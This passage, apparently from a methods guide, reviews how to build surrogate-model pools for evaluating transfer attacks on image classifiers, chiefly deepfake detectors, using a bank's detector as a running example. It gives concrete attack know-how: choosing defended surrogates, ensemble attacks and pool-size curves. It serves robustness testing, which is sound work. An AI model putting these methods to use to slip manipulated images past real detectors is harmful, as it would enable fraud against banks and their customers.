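| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The comparison is fair within a column, where the targets and images are the same. Adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by a further 35 points against adversarially trained targets and by 6 points against standard ones. Awad and colleagues also compare the 13.16% with the 32.88% in the opposite corner. This is less convincing because their figures include images that the target misclassified before the attack, and adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images.

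Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, get a different result for standard targets. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, using 18 as surrogates. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attack. Budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points the nine attacks added, on average, to the targets' error rate. The defended surrogate in the table is the one with median robustness.

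| Dataset and surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, defended | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Here, attackers did better when the surrogate matched the target. Defended surrogates were two to four times as effective against defended targets but lost most of their effect against undefended ones.

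*RobustBlack* (2024) also favours matching. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet at 4/255. LGV succeeded 87.39% of the time in the usual kind of evaluation, but only 2.17% of the time against a target with a defence from 2020. Switching to robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. The success rate of BASES, an ensemble attack, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models. BASES adjusts its surrogate weights by querying the target, so the 12.55% isn't a pure transfer result.

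All of these studies support using a defended surrogate for a defended target. Their results conflict for undefended targets, perhaps largely because they used different perturbation budgets. An adversarially trained surrogate resists small changes, so an attack limited to 4/255 may rarely fool even the surrogate, leaving few successful examples to transfer. A budget of 16/255 allows much larger changes. Similarly, in the digits experiment by Demontis and colleagues, examples built on low-complexity surrogates needed larger changes to evade detection. However, the studies also used different attacks, architectures and training methods, and none varied the budget alone to test this explanation.

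The choice of attack probably matters as well. In the ResNet-50 results from Li and colleagues, adversarially training the surrogate raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 12.2% to 52.5% against a set of ordinary image models, but lowered the success rate of the stronger attack from 64.3% to 57.0%. The two attacks would therefore lead an evaluator to opposite conclusions about whether to use adversarially trained surrogates. Jiang and Chen (2026) report a related effect for input diversity, which randomly resizes the image during the attack. It improves transfer from standard surrogates but worsens it from robust ones. An evaluator who uses the same attack on every surrogate may therefore put the robust ones at a disadvantage.

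A more robust surrogate doesn't seem, by itself, to make transfer attacks more successful. Fenaux and colleagues ranked defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of the ten as a surrogate to attack the other defended models. For the nine attacks they tested, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success fell between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. With only ten surrogates, though, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.63 to reach conventional statistical significance, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The result still suggests that an evaluator doesn't need to find the most robust model on the leaderboard.

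The benefits of matching had exceptions. On ImageNet, the two weakest attacks did slightly better against defended targets when their surrogates were undefended. On CIFAR-10, LGV worked well from defended surrogates against undefended targets. It added 85.9 points of error from the median surrogate, while no other attack added more than 24. Fenaux and colleagues think this is because LGV keeps training the surrogate without adversarial examples, which may undo the surrogate's defence.

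If an outsider wouldn't know whether the target is defended, the pool should include both defended and undefended surrogates. Leaving out defended surrogates can be a serious mistake. Against the defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points of error, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.2. On ImageNet, the figures were 3.7 and 8.2. Leaving out undefended surrogates would be at least as bad when the target is undefended, judging by the averages in the table above.

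### Picking from a long list

An evaluator can start by labelling every eligible model with its architecture family, pretraining, training data and type of training, and then make sure that the pool covers the main values of each label. This needs no access to the target. For the bank's deepfake detector, the following gaps would matter most:

| If the pool has no... | a low success rate could simply mean that... |
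|---|---|
| detector from the target's family | the outsider needs to guess the architecture |
| detector from another family | the team tested only one kind of design, which happened to transfer badly |
| detector built on the same public image model | the outsider needs the same starting point |
| detector trained on a different public face collection | the data that the team used were a poor match for the private photographs |
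| adversarially trained detector | the target is defended and the surrogates are not |

Labels can be misleading, since two models with different names may be nearly the same. One way to check is centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar the internal representations of two networks are. The evaluator runs the same images through both networks and records the activations at a chosen layer of each, as matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per image. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

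$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

If five candidates all have very high CKA with one another, they may well behave like one surrogate, and the team could replace some of them with less similar models. If the team also has the target's activations, it makes sense to include the models most and least similar to the target, to represent outsiders who guessed well and badly. The team should disclose that it used the target's internals to choose the pool, because an outsider couldn't have done so.

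CKA measures how similarly two networks represent ordinary images, but a transfer attack depends on how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. Two networks could have similar representations and still be vulnerable to quite different perturbations, so CKA is not a substitute for gradient alignment.

An attacker with a few queries could instead send the target ordinary inputs and pick the surrogate whose answers best match the target's. Because these inputs are unaltered, a defender might not notice anything odd. This works better when the target returns scores for many classes than when it returns one of two labels. The bank's outsider would get at most five pass-or-fail answers, which would probably not separate the candidates, since competent detectors agree about most photographs. Those queries would also use up the attempts that the outsider needs for the attack. If anyone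 can easily query the target, an evaluator should treat this as a separate scenario, in which the attack still relies only on transfer but the attacker has used the target's answers to choose the surrogate.

### Surrogates that helped to train a defence

Some developers defend against transfer attacks by building adversarial examples on public models and training their own classifier to label those examples correctly. If the evaluator then uses the same public models as surrogates, a low attack success rate shows that the classifier learned to resist attacks built on those models, but it may be no more robust than before to attacks built on others.

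Suppose a developer trains a malware detector against four public surrogates. In the evaluation, attacks built on those four succeed 5% of the time, while attacks built on four new surrogates succeed 35% of the time. The average over all eight is 20%, which matches neither group's rate. Adding more of the training surrogates to the evaluation would lower the average without making the detector safer.

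The four training surrogates still belong in the evaluation, because attackers can download them too and the defender deserves credit for stopping attacks built on them. But the evaluator should report them separately, labelled as surrogates used in training, because only surrogates left out of training can show whether the protection generalises.

A surrogate can differ from the models used in training and still be too similar to count as unseen. If the developer trained against ResNet-50, a ResNet-101 trained on the same data is closely related to it, and the findings of Brau and colleagues suggest that similarity within a model family matters a great deal. A stricter test keeps a whole family out of training and uses it only for evaluation. Adversarially trained surrogates can be held out in the same way, since a defence trained only on examples from standard models may do badly against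 examples from adversarially trained ones.

Outside evaluators who don't know which models the developer used can ask for a list. If they don't get one, they can include models released after the developer finished training. Newer models that are eligible on the evaluation date belong in the pool anyway. The BASES result from Djilani and colleagues depended on robust models that other researchers had published as defences. Each such release gives attackers another possible surrogate, so a defence that did well against last year's public models needs testing against this year's too.

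## Deciding how many surrogates are enough

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend more than two surrogates, at least one similar to the target and one dissimilar, and suggest that five or more would be better. They do not derive these numbers, and they admit that the right number should depend on the complexity of the model under test, which is hard to quantify. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, report that research on attacks that combine several surrogates typically uses fewer than five.

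No fixed number suits every target, because the value of another surrogate depends on which attacks were found using the earlier ones. An evaluator can measure this by plotting attack success rate against the number of surrogates.

### The pool-size curve

Suppose that, for a given input, the evaluator builds an adversarial example on each of $S$ surrogates and sends them all to the target, and $m$ of them fool it. A smaller pool of $k$ surrogates, picked at random from the $S$, might have included none of the $m$ surrogates whose examples succeeded.

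There are $\binom{S}{k}$ equally likely ways to pick the smaller pool. It misses only if all $k$ surrogates come from the $S-m$ that failed, which can happen in $\binom{S-m}{k}$ ways. The probability that it contains at least one successful surrogate is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{S-m}{k}}{\binom{S}{k}}.$$

With $S=10$, $m=2$ and $k=3$, this is $1 - 56/120$, or 53.3%. Averaging over all the inputs in $C_t$, those the target classified correctly before the attack, gives the curve:

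$$R(k) = \frac{1}{|C_t|}\sum_{x \in C_t}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{S-m_x}{k}}{\binom{S}{k}}\right]$$

The left end, $R(1)$, is the source-averaged rate, and the right end, $R(S)$, is the pool worst-case rate. Averaging over random subsets removes the effect of order. If the evaluator instead added surrogates one by one and started with the strongest, the curve would flatten early because of that order.

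As an example, suppose the bank's team attacks its detector with 1,000 manipulated photographs and ten surrogates:

| Surrogates that fool the detector | Photographs | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 20% | 53.3% | 77.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 13% | 18.3% | 22.8% | 30% |

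Photographs that all ten surrogates get past the detector add the same amount to the curve at every pool size, while those that only one surrogate gets past it add an amount that grows in proportion to pool size. A curve that is still climbing at the largest pool size therefore means many successes came from only one or two surrogates. More surrogates would probably find further successes, so the pool's total understates the risk. A curve that has flattened means the surrogates mostly succeed on the same inputs, and another model of the same kinds would probably add little.

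### Overlap between surrogates

Two pools can have the same average success rate and very different totals. Suppose each surrogate fools the target on 10% of inputs. The totals then depend on whether the surrogates succeed independently or all on the same inputs:

| Surrogates in the pool | Independent successes | Same inputs every time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

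The middle column is $1 - 0.9^k$. Three independent surrogates would reach 27%, so they would be more useful than ten near-copies of one model.

Real pools probably fall between full overlap and full independence. In the deepfake experiments by Mamede and colleagues, the average success rates of the two attacks add up to 26.73%. If every surrogate had fooled the target on the same images, the two attacks together could not have exceeded that rate. The worst-case rate was 64.48%, so different surrogates must have succeeded on different images. But ten fully independent surrogates with the better attack's average rate would have reached about 89%.

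Near-copies also distort the curve. Suppose a pool of 20 consists of four unrelated families, each with five near-identical models, and each family fools the target on 10% of inputs. The total is 34%, and the curve is flat at the end because all five models in a family succeed on the same inputs. If the evaluator counts each family as a single surrogate, the curve still climbs steeply in its last step, from 27% to 34%, and a fifth family would probably add several more points. It is therefore worth drawing the curve twice, once over models and once over families, where $m$ in the second curve is the number of families with at least one success.

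Neither version measures the effect of adding kinds of model missing from the pool, because the random subsets contain only models already in it. If the pool has no adversarially trained surrogates, for example, the attack success rate against a defended target could level off at a low value, and the evaluation would miss the much stronger attacks that Fenaux and colleagues built on defended surrogates.

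### One joint example or several separate ones

The formula applies to separate examples, each built on one surrogate. A joint attack, or ensemble attack, builds a single example on all of them. In its simplest form, it looks for the change that most increases the average loss:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f_i(x+\delta), y)$$

A joint example suits a one-shot attacker, who can send only one file. A retrying attacker can send several separate examples, so the relevant point on the curve is the number of attempts. The bank's outsider has five attempts, so the relevant value is $R(5)$, not $R(10)$, which assumes ten. $R(5)$, or 22.8% in the example above, estimates the success rate of someone who picks five of the ten surrogates at random and sends one example from each.

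An attacker who can retry can also send several joint examples, each with different weights on the surrogates. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, which introduced BASES, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) made a sequence of these examples by tuning the weights on VGG-19, which stood in for the real target. They then sent the examples in order to six other models until one worked. In targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, success was almost 100% on five of the models. On ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, it rose from 18% to 63%. Cai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its architecture, which differed from that of most surrogates. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer.

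Adding a surrogate can never lower the total for separate examples, since the earlier examples still count. A joint example can get worse, because optimizing it involves trade-offs among more models. The joint curve also has no shortcut like the formula above, because every subset of surrogates produces a different example and the evaluator has to run a new attack for each subset.

### Measured effects of joint attacks

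Yang and colleagues tested joint attacks from up to 20 ImageNet models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, on eight targets, including two transformers and four defended models. The table shows average success rates for three of their attacks. The last column shows their own method, which draws four surrogates at random from the 20 in each round instead of using the same four throughout.

| Attack | Same 4 surrogates | All 20 surrogates | 4 of 20, redrawn each round |
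|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MI) | 72.6% | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| Input diversity (DI) | 86.5% | 96.8% | 90.6% |
| Frequency changes (SSA) | 92.6% | 97.7% | 95.9% |

For the momentum attack, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds, an evaluator with four surrogates would have underestimated the success rate by about 21 points. For the strongest attack, the shortfall was only 5 points, partly because its success rate was already close to 100%. The number of surrogates needed therefore depends on the attack, and the evaluator should plot the curve using the same attack and budget as the evaluation. When Yang and colleagues let their own method draw from up to 40 models, the gains slowed after about 20.

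Going from four to 20 surrogates raised the momentum attack's success rate against Swin-B from 52.0% to 87.4%, even though none of the 20 was a transformer. A larger pool can apparently partly make up for a missing model family, at least with this fairly large budget.

Yang and colleagues also compared four surrogates from one family with four from different families. Two of the eight targets were also in one of the surrogate pools. On the other six, the mixed pool averaged 71.9%, compared with 69.9% for four DenseNets, 67.4% for four DPNs, 65.6% for four ResNets and 55.2% for four VGGs. Mixing helped mainly by avoiding a bad choice of family. Three surrogates from the mixed pool reached only 65.5%, less than the four DenseNets, so variety did not always make up for having one fewer model.

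Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates. They ran targeted attacks on seven ImageNet models with a budget of 8/255, using random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 models. The success rate closely followed

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, $\alpha$ depends on the target model, and $C$ also varies with the attack settings and the label the attacker wants. Under this law, each doubling adds the same number of points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The law has to fail before the rate reaches 100%. For untargeted attacks, they cut the budget to 2/255, because success would otherwise have reached 100% too quickly to show a trend.

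With few surrogates, the results varied a lot depending on which models were in the ensemble, so a single run with three surrogates is a poor guide to how well three surrogates usually work.

The logarithmic law held only for attacks designed to reconcile the surrogates' gradients. With plain averaging, the gradients increasingly cancelled out as the ensemble grew, and success rose less. Yang and colleagues got steady gains from plain averaging, but their attacks were untargeted and had twice the budget, which may explain the difference. The more elaborate methods are not always better. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, with four surrogates, a reconciling method called CWA reached 65.1%, compared with 79.0% for plain averaging. An evaluator with a large pool should probably try both.

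Larger ensembles of ordinary models also did better against defences. Liu and colleagues report improvements of more than 20% against two adversarially trained models and more than 70% against a defence that removes noise from the input. But Djilani and colleagues recorded low success rates against defended targets, so a large pool of undefended surrogates is a doubtful replacement for a few defended ones.

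These effects make published attacks hard to compare. Brau and colleagues list the number of surrogates used by eight ensemble attacks. Six used three or four, one used 10, and BASES used 20. In tests by Cai and colleagues, BASES did better with 10 surrogates than with four, and better still with 20. Any difference between BASES and an attack that used three surrogates may therefore come more from the pool than from the algorithm.

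### What the theory supports

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, work presented at the ICML conference in 2025, give a theoretical reason for using more surrogates. They define the transferability error of a joint example $z$ as the gap between two expected losses, taken over all the models that the target might be:

$$TE(z,\epsilon) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$$

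Here $z^*$ is the most transferable example within the budget. An attacker cannot find it directly, because that would require every possible model, so the attacker maximises the average loss over $N$ surrogates instead. Yao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$TE(z,\epsilon) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}.$$

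$\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how flexibly inputs can produce different patterns of loss across the surrogates, and it is smaller for simpler models. $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, and $\alpha > 1$ is a free parameter (unrelated to the slope above) with $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$. $H$ is 1 when the surrogates are independent and grows as they become more dependent, which can cancel the benefit of a larger $N$.

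For the neural networks that Yao and colleagues analyse, $\mathcal{R}_N$ has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If dependence and model complexity stay the same, halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many surrogates. But this is only an upper bound on the error, so an evaluator can't use it to show that 12 surrogates are enough. The main theorem also assumes that the target comes from the same space of models as the surrogates, so it doesn't cover a target of a different kind.

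In one set of experiments, joint attacks on a ResNet-18 succeeded more often as the ensemble grew to as many as 18 small networks. The evidence that diverse surrogates help was weaker. Diversity, measured as the variance of the surrogates' predictions on the adversarial example, was about 100 times smaller on CIFAR-10 than the part of the loss that reflects their average prediction. This variance doesn't directly measure variety in architecture or training, so the result doesn't show that mixing model families is unimportant.

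### When to stop, and what another model costs

A stopping rule is safer if it uses the last doubling of the pool-size curve rather than the last step. The last step equals the share of inputs on which exactly one surrogate succeeded, divided by $S$, so it is small in any large pool, even if adding many more surrogates would still help. With 20 independent surrogates that each succeed on 10% of inputs, the last one adds only 1.4 points, but the second ten together added 23 points, and another 20 would add about 11.

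A workable rule is to choose a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and a compute limit before attacking the target. The evaluator then adds surrogates until all three of these hold:

- The pool covers every kind of model that the evaluator planned to include.
- The last doubling, $R(S) - R(S/2)$, added less than the margin.
- Leaving out any one family lowers the pool's total by less than the margin.

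If the compute runs out first, the evaluator should report that the curve was still rising and treat the total as a lower bound. The test set also has to be large enough for the margin, since two percentage points are 20 inputs out of 1,000 but only two out of 100. The evaluator may use the target's results to decide whether to add more surrogates, but shouldn't use them to drop surrogates that did badly, because that would inflate the average.

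If examples are generated separately for each surrogate, the work grows in proportion to the number of surrogates. With 1,000 inputs and 100 rounds, each new model requires 100,000 gradient computations and 1,000 queries to the target, plus training if the model isn't available to download. Computing the curve adds almost no work, since the formula uses only a record of which examples worked.

A joint attack on 20 surrogates needs about as many gradients as 20 separate attacks, but often more memory, because it may hold all the models at once. Cai and colleagues measured about 2.4 seconds per image with four surrogates, 9.6 with 10 and 18 with 20, on one graphics card. Yang and colleagues reported that 20 surrogates take five times as much time and memory as four. Their method avoids most of that increase by redrawing four surrogates in each round.

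A full joint curve takes much more compute. Ten random subsets at each of the sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 require as many gradients as 310 single-surrogate attacks. An evaluator with limited compute could use separate examples to draw the curve and choose the pool, then run one joint attack on the whole pool and report its success rate separately.

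## Separating the effects of architecture, pretraining and training data

Knowing why some surrogates in a pool succeed much more often than others can help the operator decide what to keep secret. The operator has a reason to keep the target's architecture secret if the successful surrogates share it, but secrecy about the training data matters more if they share that instead. Because surrogates usually differ in several ways at once, an evaluator who relies on a simple average can attribute the success to the wrong difference.

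Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time when surrogate and target share both their backbone (the main body of the network, such as ResNet-50) and their training data. They succeed 20% of the time when the two models share only one of these, and 10% when they share neither. Each shared property therefore adds 10 points. Now suppose the evaluator has 20 surrogate-target pairs, distributed like this:

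| | Same training data | Different training data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 8 pairs at 30% | 2 pairs at 20% | 28% |
| Different backbone | 2 pairs at 20% | 8 pairs at 10% | 12% |

The averages differ by 16 points, but the backbone accounts for only 10 of them. The other 6 arise because pairs with the same backbone also tend to share their data. A matched comparison removes this confounding by looking only at pairs within the same column, and the gap is 10 points in every column. Pools of downloaded models can easily be this unbalanced, since models from one developer often share both code and data.

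### Sixty detectors in every combination

Mamede and colleagues avoided the imbalance by training every combination of three properties themselves, which is called a full factorial design. Their 60 deepfake detectors combine:

- Six backbones, of which three are convolutional networks (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three are transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T).
- Two kinds of pretraining, the general training a backbone gets before a developer adapts it to deepfakes. One used ImageNet and the other used face recognition.
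- Five training sets of manipulated faces. Four contain a single type of manipulation (face swapping, face reenactment, fully synthetic faces or face editing), and the fifth combines all four.

Each of the 60 detectors served as a surrogate for altering the same 2,000 manipulated images, and the altered images were tested on the other 59 detectors. This gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack. The order matters because an attack may transfer well from one detector to another but badly in the opposite direction.

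The two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, each had a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack combines several attack methods, and CW-EOT looks for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and added noise.

### The matched estimate

To measure the effect of sharing a backbone, Mamede and colleagues sort the pairs into strata. Within a stratum, all surrogates have the same pretraining and training data, and all targets have the same pretraining and training data, which may differ from the surrogates'. In one stratum, for example, every surrogate was pretrained on ImageNet and trained on swapped faces, while every target was pretrained for face recognition and trained on edited faces. Six possible surrogates and six possible targets make 36 pairs, of which 6 share a backbone and 30 do not.

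Within stratum $h$, the difference in average success rate is

$$d_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same backbone}} \mathrm{ASR}_{s \to t} \; - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{different backbone}} \mathrm{ASR}_{s \to t}$$

and the estimated effect, or contrast, is the plain average of these differences over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of usable strata:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} d_h.$$

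Only 90 of the 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 strata are usable. In the other 10, surrogate and target have the same pretraining and the same training data, so a pair that also shared a backbone would be a detector attacking itself, which is a white-box attack. These strata therefore have no same-backbone pairs to compare with the different-backbone pairs. A second training run of each configuration would provide them, because two separately trained copies could attack each other.

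The other contrasts work the same way. The strata for pretraining fix both backbones and both training sets, and those for training data fix both backbones and both kinds of pretraining. The training-data contrast leaves out detectors trained on all four manipulation types, since their data overlap with every other detector's. A fourth contrast tests whether sharing only the broader family, convolutional or transformer, helps transfer. It leaves out pairs with the same backbone, which would otherwise inflate the estimate.

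The estimate also controls for the overall strength of each backbone, because in every stratum each backbone serves as surrogate and as target equally often on both sides of the comparison. If a backbone is a good surrogate against every target, it raises both averages by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

In a balanced design like this one, raw averages are close to the matched estimates. Under AutoAttack, the average success rate was 12% within each pretraining group and 2% or 3% across groups. The gap is about 9.5 points, compared with a matched estimate of 9.39. Matching matters much more for an unbalanced pool like the one in the first example.

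### Uncertainty when every detector appears many times

The 3,540 success rates are not independent, because each detector appears in 118 pairs, 59 times as surrogate and 59 times as target. One unusually fragile detector therefore raises the 59 rates where it is the target. Treating the pairs as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are.

Mamede and colleagues therefore use a delete-one-detector jackknife:

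1. Remove one detector and every pair that contains it.
2. Rebuild the strata and recompute the contrast from the remaining pairs.
3. Put the detector back and repeat with the next one, until each has been left out once.
4. Compute the standard error from how much the results vary.

With $G$ detectors, $\hat{\Delta}_{(-g)}$ for the contrast without detector $g$, and $\bar{\Delta}$ for the mean of these values, the standard error is

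$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\hat{\Delta}_{(-g)} - \bar{\Delta}\right)^2}.$$

The jackknife multiplies the sum of squares by $(G-1)/G$, whereas the formula for an ordinary average of $G$ measurements would divide it by $G(G-1)$. The jackknife needs the larger factor because the recomputed contrasts share nearly all their data and so vary little. For the backbone contrast under AutoAttack, the published 95% interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, which corresponds to a typical shift of only 0.23 points from leaving out one detector.

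The interval is probably too narrow for backbones outside the study. Ten detectors share each backbone, so deleting one detector leaves nine similar ones, and six backbones are a small sample of the designs an attacker might use. As a partial check, Mamede and colleagues removed all the detectors with a given backbone, and then all those with a given training set. The main ordering of the effects stayed the same after every removal.

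They also ran 19 significance tests. If no real effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or about 62%. Holm's correction limits this chance to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by 19, the next by 18 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

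The correction can change whether a result counts as significant. Under AutoAttack, transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was 2.30 points lower than in the opposite direction (95% interval −4.48 to −0.11). The p-value of about 0.04 would be significant on its own, but it was the 13th smallest of 19, so Holm's method multiplies it by 7. The adjusted value is 0.28, which is not significant.

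### Different attacks, different factors

The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Shared property | Strata | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 90 | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 870 | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 132 | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
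| Architecture family only | 100 | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

All eight effects remain significant after Holm's correction. Under AutoAttack, sharing the exact backbone helped the attacker most, more than twice as much as sharing pretraining. Under CW-EOT, pretraining and training data mattered more than the backbone. The effects also differ significantly between the two attacks, except for the effect of architecture family.

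Some of these differences may arise because CW-EOT had a higher average success rate than AutoAttack (19.52%, compared with 7.21%), which leaves more room for large gaps in percentage points. The pretraining effect is about 1.3 times the average under AutoAttack and 1.1 times under CW-EOT, so pretraining may matter about equally for both. The difference in averages less easily explains the other changes, because the backbone effect falls from about 3.1 times the average under AutoAttack to 0.7 times under CW-EOT, while the training-data effect rises from about 0.4 times to 1.0 times.

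Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with a shared backbone are sensitive to similar small changes, that detectors with shared training data learn similar cues, and that each attack exploits one kind of similarity more than the other. This remains a hypothesis because they did not measure gradients or internal representations. Whether or not it is right, an evaluator can't assume that effects measured with one attack hold for another. For example, someone who used only AutoAttack might conclude that training data hardly matters.

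The pretraining result matters most to the bank, because an outsider can download the public image model its detector started from. Under both attacks, enough of the pretraining remained after fine-tuning on deepfakes to help an attacker whose model had the same pretraining.

None of the six tests of transfer direction found a significant effect. They compared transfer in each direction between transformers and convolutional networks, between the two kinds of pretraining, and between detectors trained on all manipulation types and those trained on one. The results do not support Li and colleagues' suggestion that transfer is easier from transformers to convolutional networks. The AutoAttack estimate is in the opposite direction, and the CW-EOT estimate is close to zero.

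The effects could still be large even though none was significant. For detectors trained on all manipulation types under CW-EOT, the interval runs from −14.92 to 16.53 points, so a broader training set could make a surrogate much better or much worse.

### What the labels still combine

A factorial design can separate the effects of properties only if the researchers varied them independently. Mamede and colleagues changed other training settings along with the pretraining. They trained most of the ImageNet-pretrained detectors with the Adam optimiser, but all of the detectors pretrained on face recognition with a variant, AdamW. The scaling of the input pixels also differed for most backbones. For DeiT-S, the backbone's learning rate was about seven times higher after face-recognition pretraining, and the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) was about 270 times lower. The comparison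 therefore measures the combined effect of pretraining and these settings.

The backbone effect has a similar complication. For face recognition, Mamede and colleagues pretrained each backbone once and reused the parameters for all five training sets. Two detectors with the same backbone and the same face-recognition pretraining therefore started from identical parameters, and the same is presumably true of the ImageNet versions. Surrogate and target have the same pretraining in 40 of the 90 backbone strata, so part of the backbone effect there may come from the shared starting point. The other 50, where pretraining differs, isolate the architecture better. The published transfer matrices are complete, so anyone can compute the backbone effect separately for each group.

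The detectors all learned from the same authentic images, and only the manipulated images in their training data differed. An outsider attacking the bank would also lack its authentic customer photographs, so the 19-point effect may understate that outsider's disadvantage. Overlap in training data also predicted transfer imperfectly. Under CW-EOT, success rates were 24% to 34% between detectors trained on the combined set and detectors trained on swapped, reenacted or synthetic faces. They were only 13% to 14% between detectors trained on the combined set and those trained on edited faces, although the combined set included edited faces too.

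Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once, tested no defended detectors and studied a single task. The single run is less of a problem for the average effects than for individual entries in the matrix, because the averages combine many detectors and the jackknife captures much of the variation from one trained detector to another. An unusually high rate in one entry could reflect either a real match or a lucky training run. The effects may also rank quite differently for malware detectors or adversarially trained models.

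### Four pipelines where everything changed at once

*Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2020) studied four detectors from the three best entries in a public deepfake detection competition. Each detector finds and crops the face, then classifies the crop. Two of the detectors use the same classifier, EfficientNet-B7, but come from different teams and find faces with different software. The other two come from a single team and use the same face-finding software but different classifiers.

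The attack resembled CW-EOT in that it averaged over random shifts, rescaling and noise. The table shows its success rates on videos.

| Surrogate | B7 (Selim) | B7 (NTech Lab) | Xception (WM) | B3 (WM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 (Selim) | – | 89.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (NTech Lab) | 99.0% | – | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Xception (WM) | 49.0% | 33.5% | – | 46.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 (WM) | 46.5% | 35.0% | 47.5% | – |

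Neekhara and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer best between models with the same architecture. The two surrogate-target pairs in which both models are B7s averaged 94%, 40 points above the 54% average for the other ten pairs. But the B7 detectors were good surrogates against every target. Their attacks averaged 71% against the two WM detectors, so the gap shrinks to 23 points when the surrogates are held fixed.

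Even the smaller gap comes from a single pair of detectors, and it depends on the attack. Without the random changes, attacks built on Selim's B7 fooled NTech Lab's B7 on 59.5% of videos and the Xception detector on 57.0%, so the shared architecture made almost no difference. The size of the change to the videos also varied, because both attacks stopped once the surrogate was confident in the wrong label. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the average change in the table was 0.018 for NTech Lab's detector and 0.010 for Selim's.

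The two WM detectors share a team and face-finding software, yet attacks built on one were no more successful against the other (46.0% and 47.5%) than against Selim's detector (49.0% and 46.5%). Shared face-finding software may not help attacks transfer, or the difference in classifiers may have hidden its effect. Four detectors are too few to tell which explanation is right. The experiment does show that attacks can transfer from one complete detection system to another, which was its main purpose.

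### Training settings

The ranking of surrogates that share an architecture but differ in training can change with the attack. Li and colleagues tested three such models, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, against 15 additional targets. Under their strong general-purpose attack, DeiT-B was the weakest surrogate, with an average success rate of 51.2%, compared with 57.9% for ViT-B and 57.7% for BEiT-B. When they added a technique for vision transformers, DeiT-B became the strongest at 63.6%, and ViT-B fell to 50.3%.

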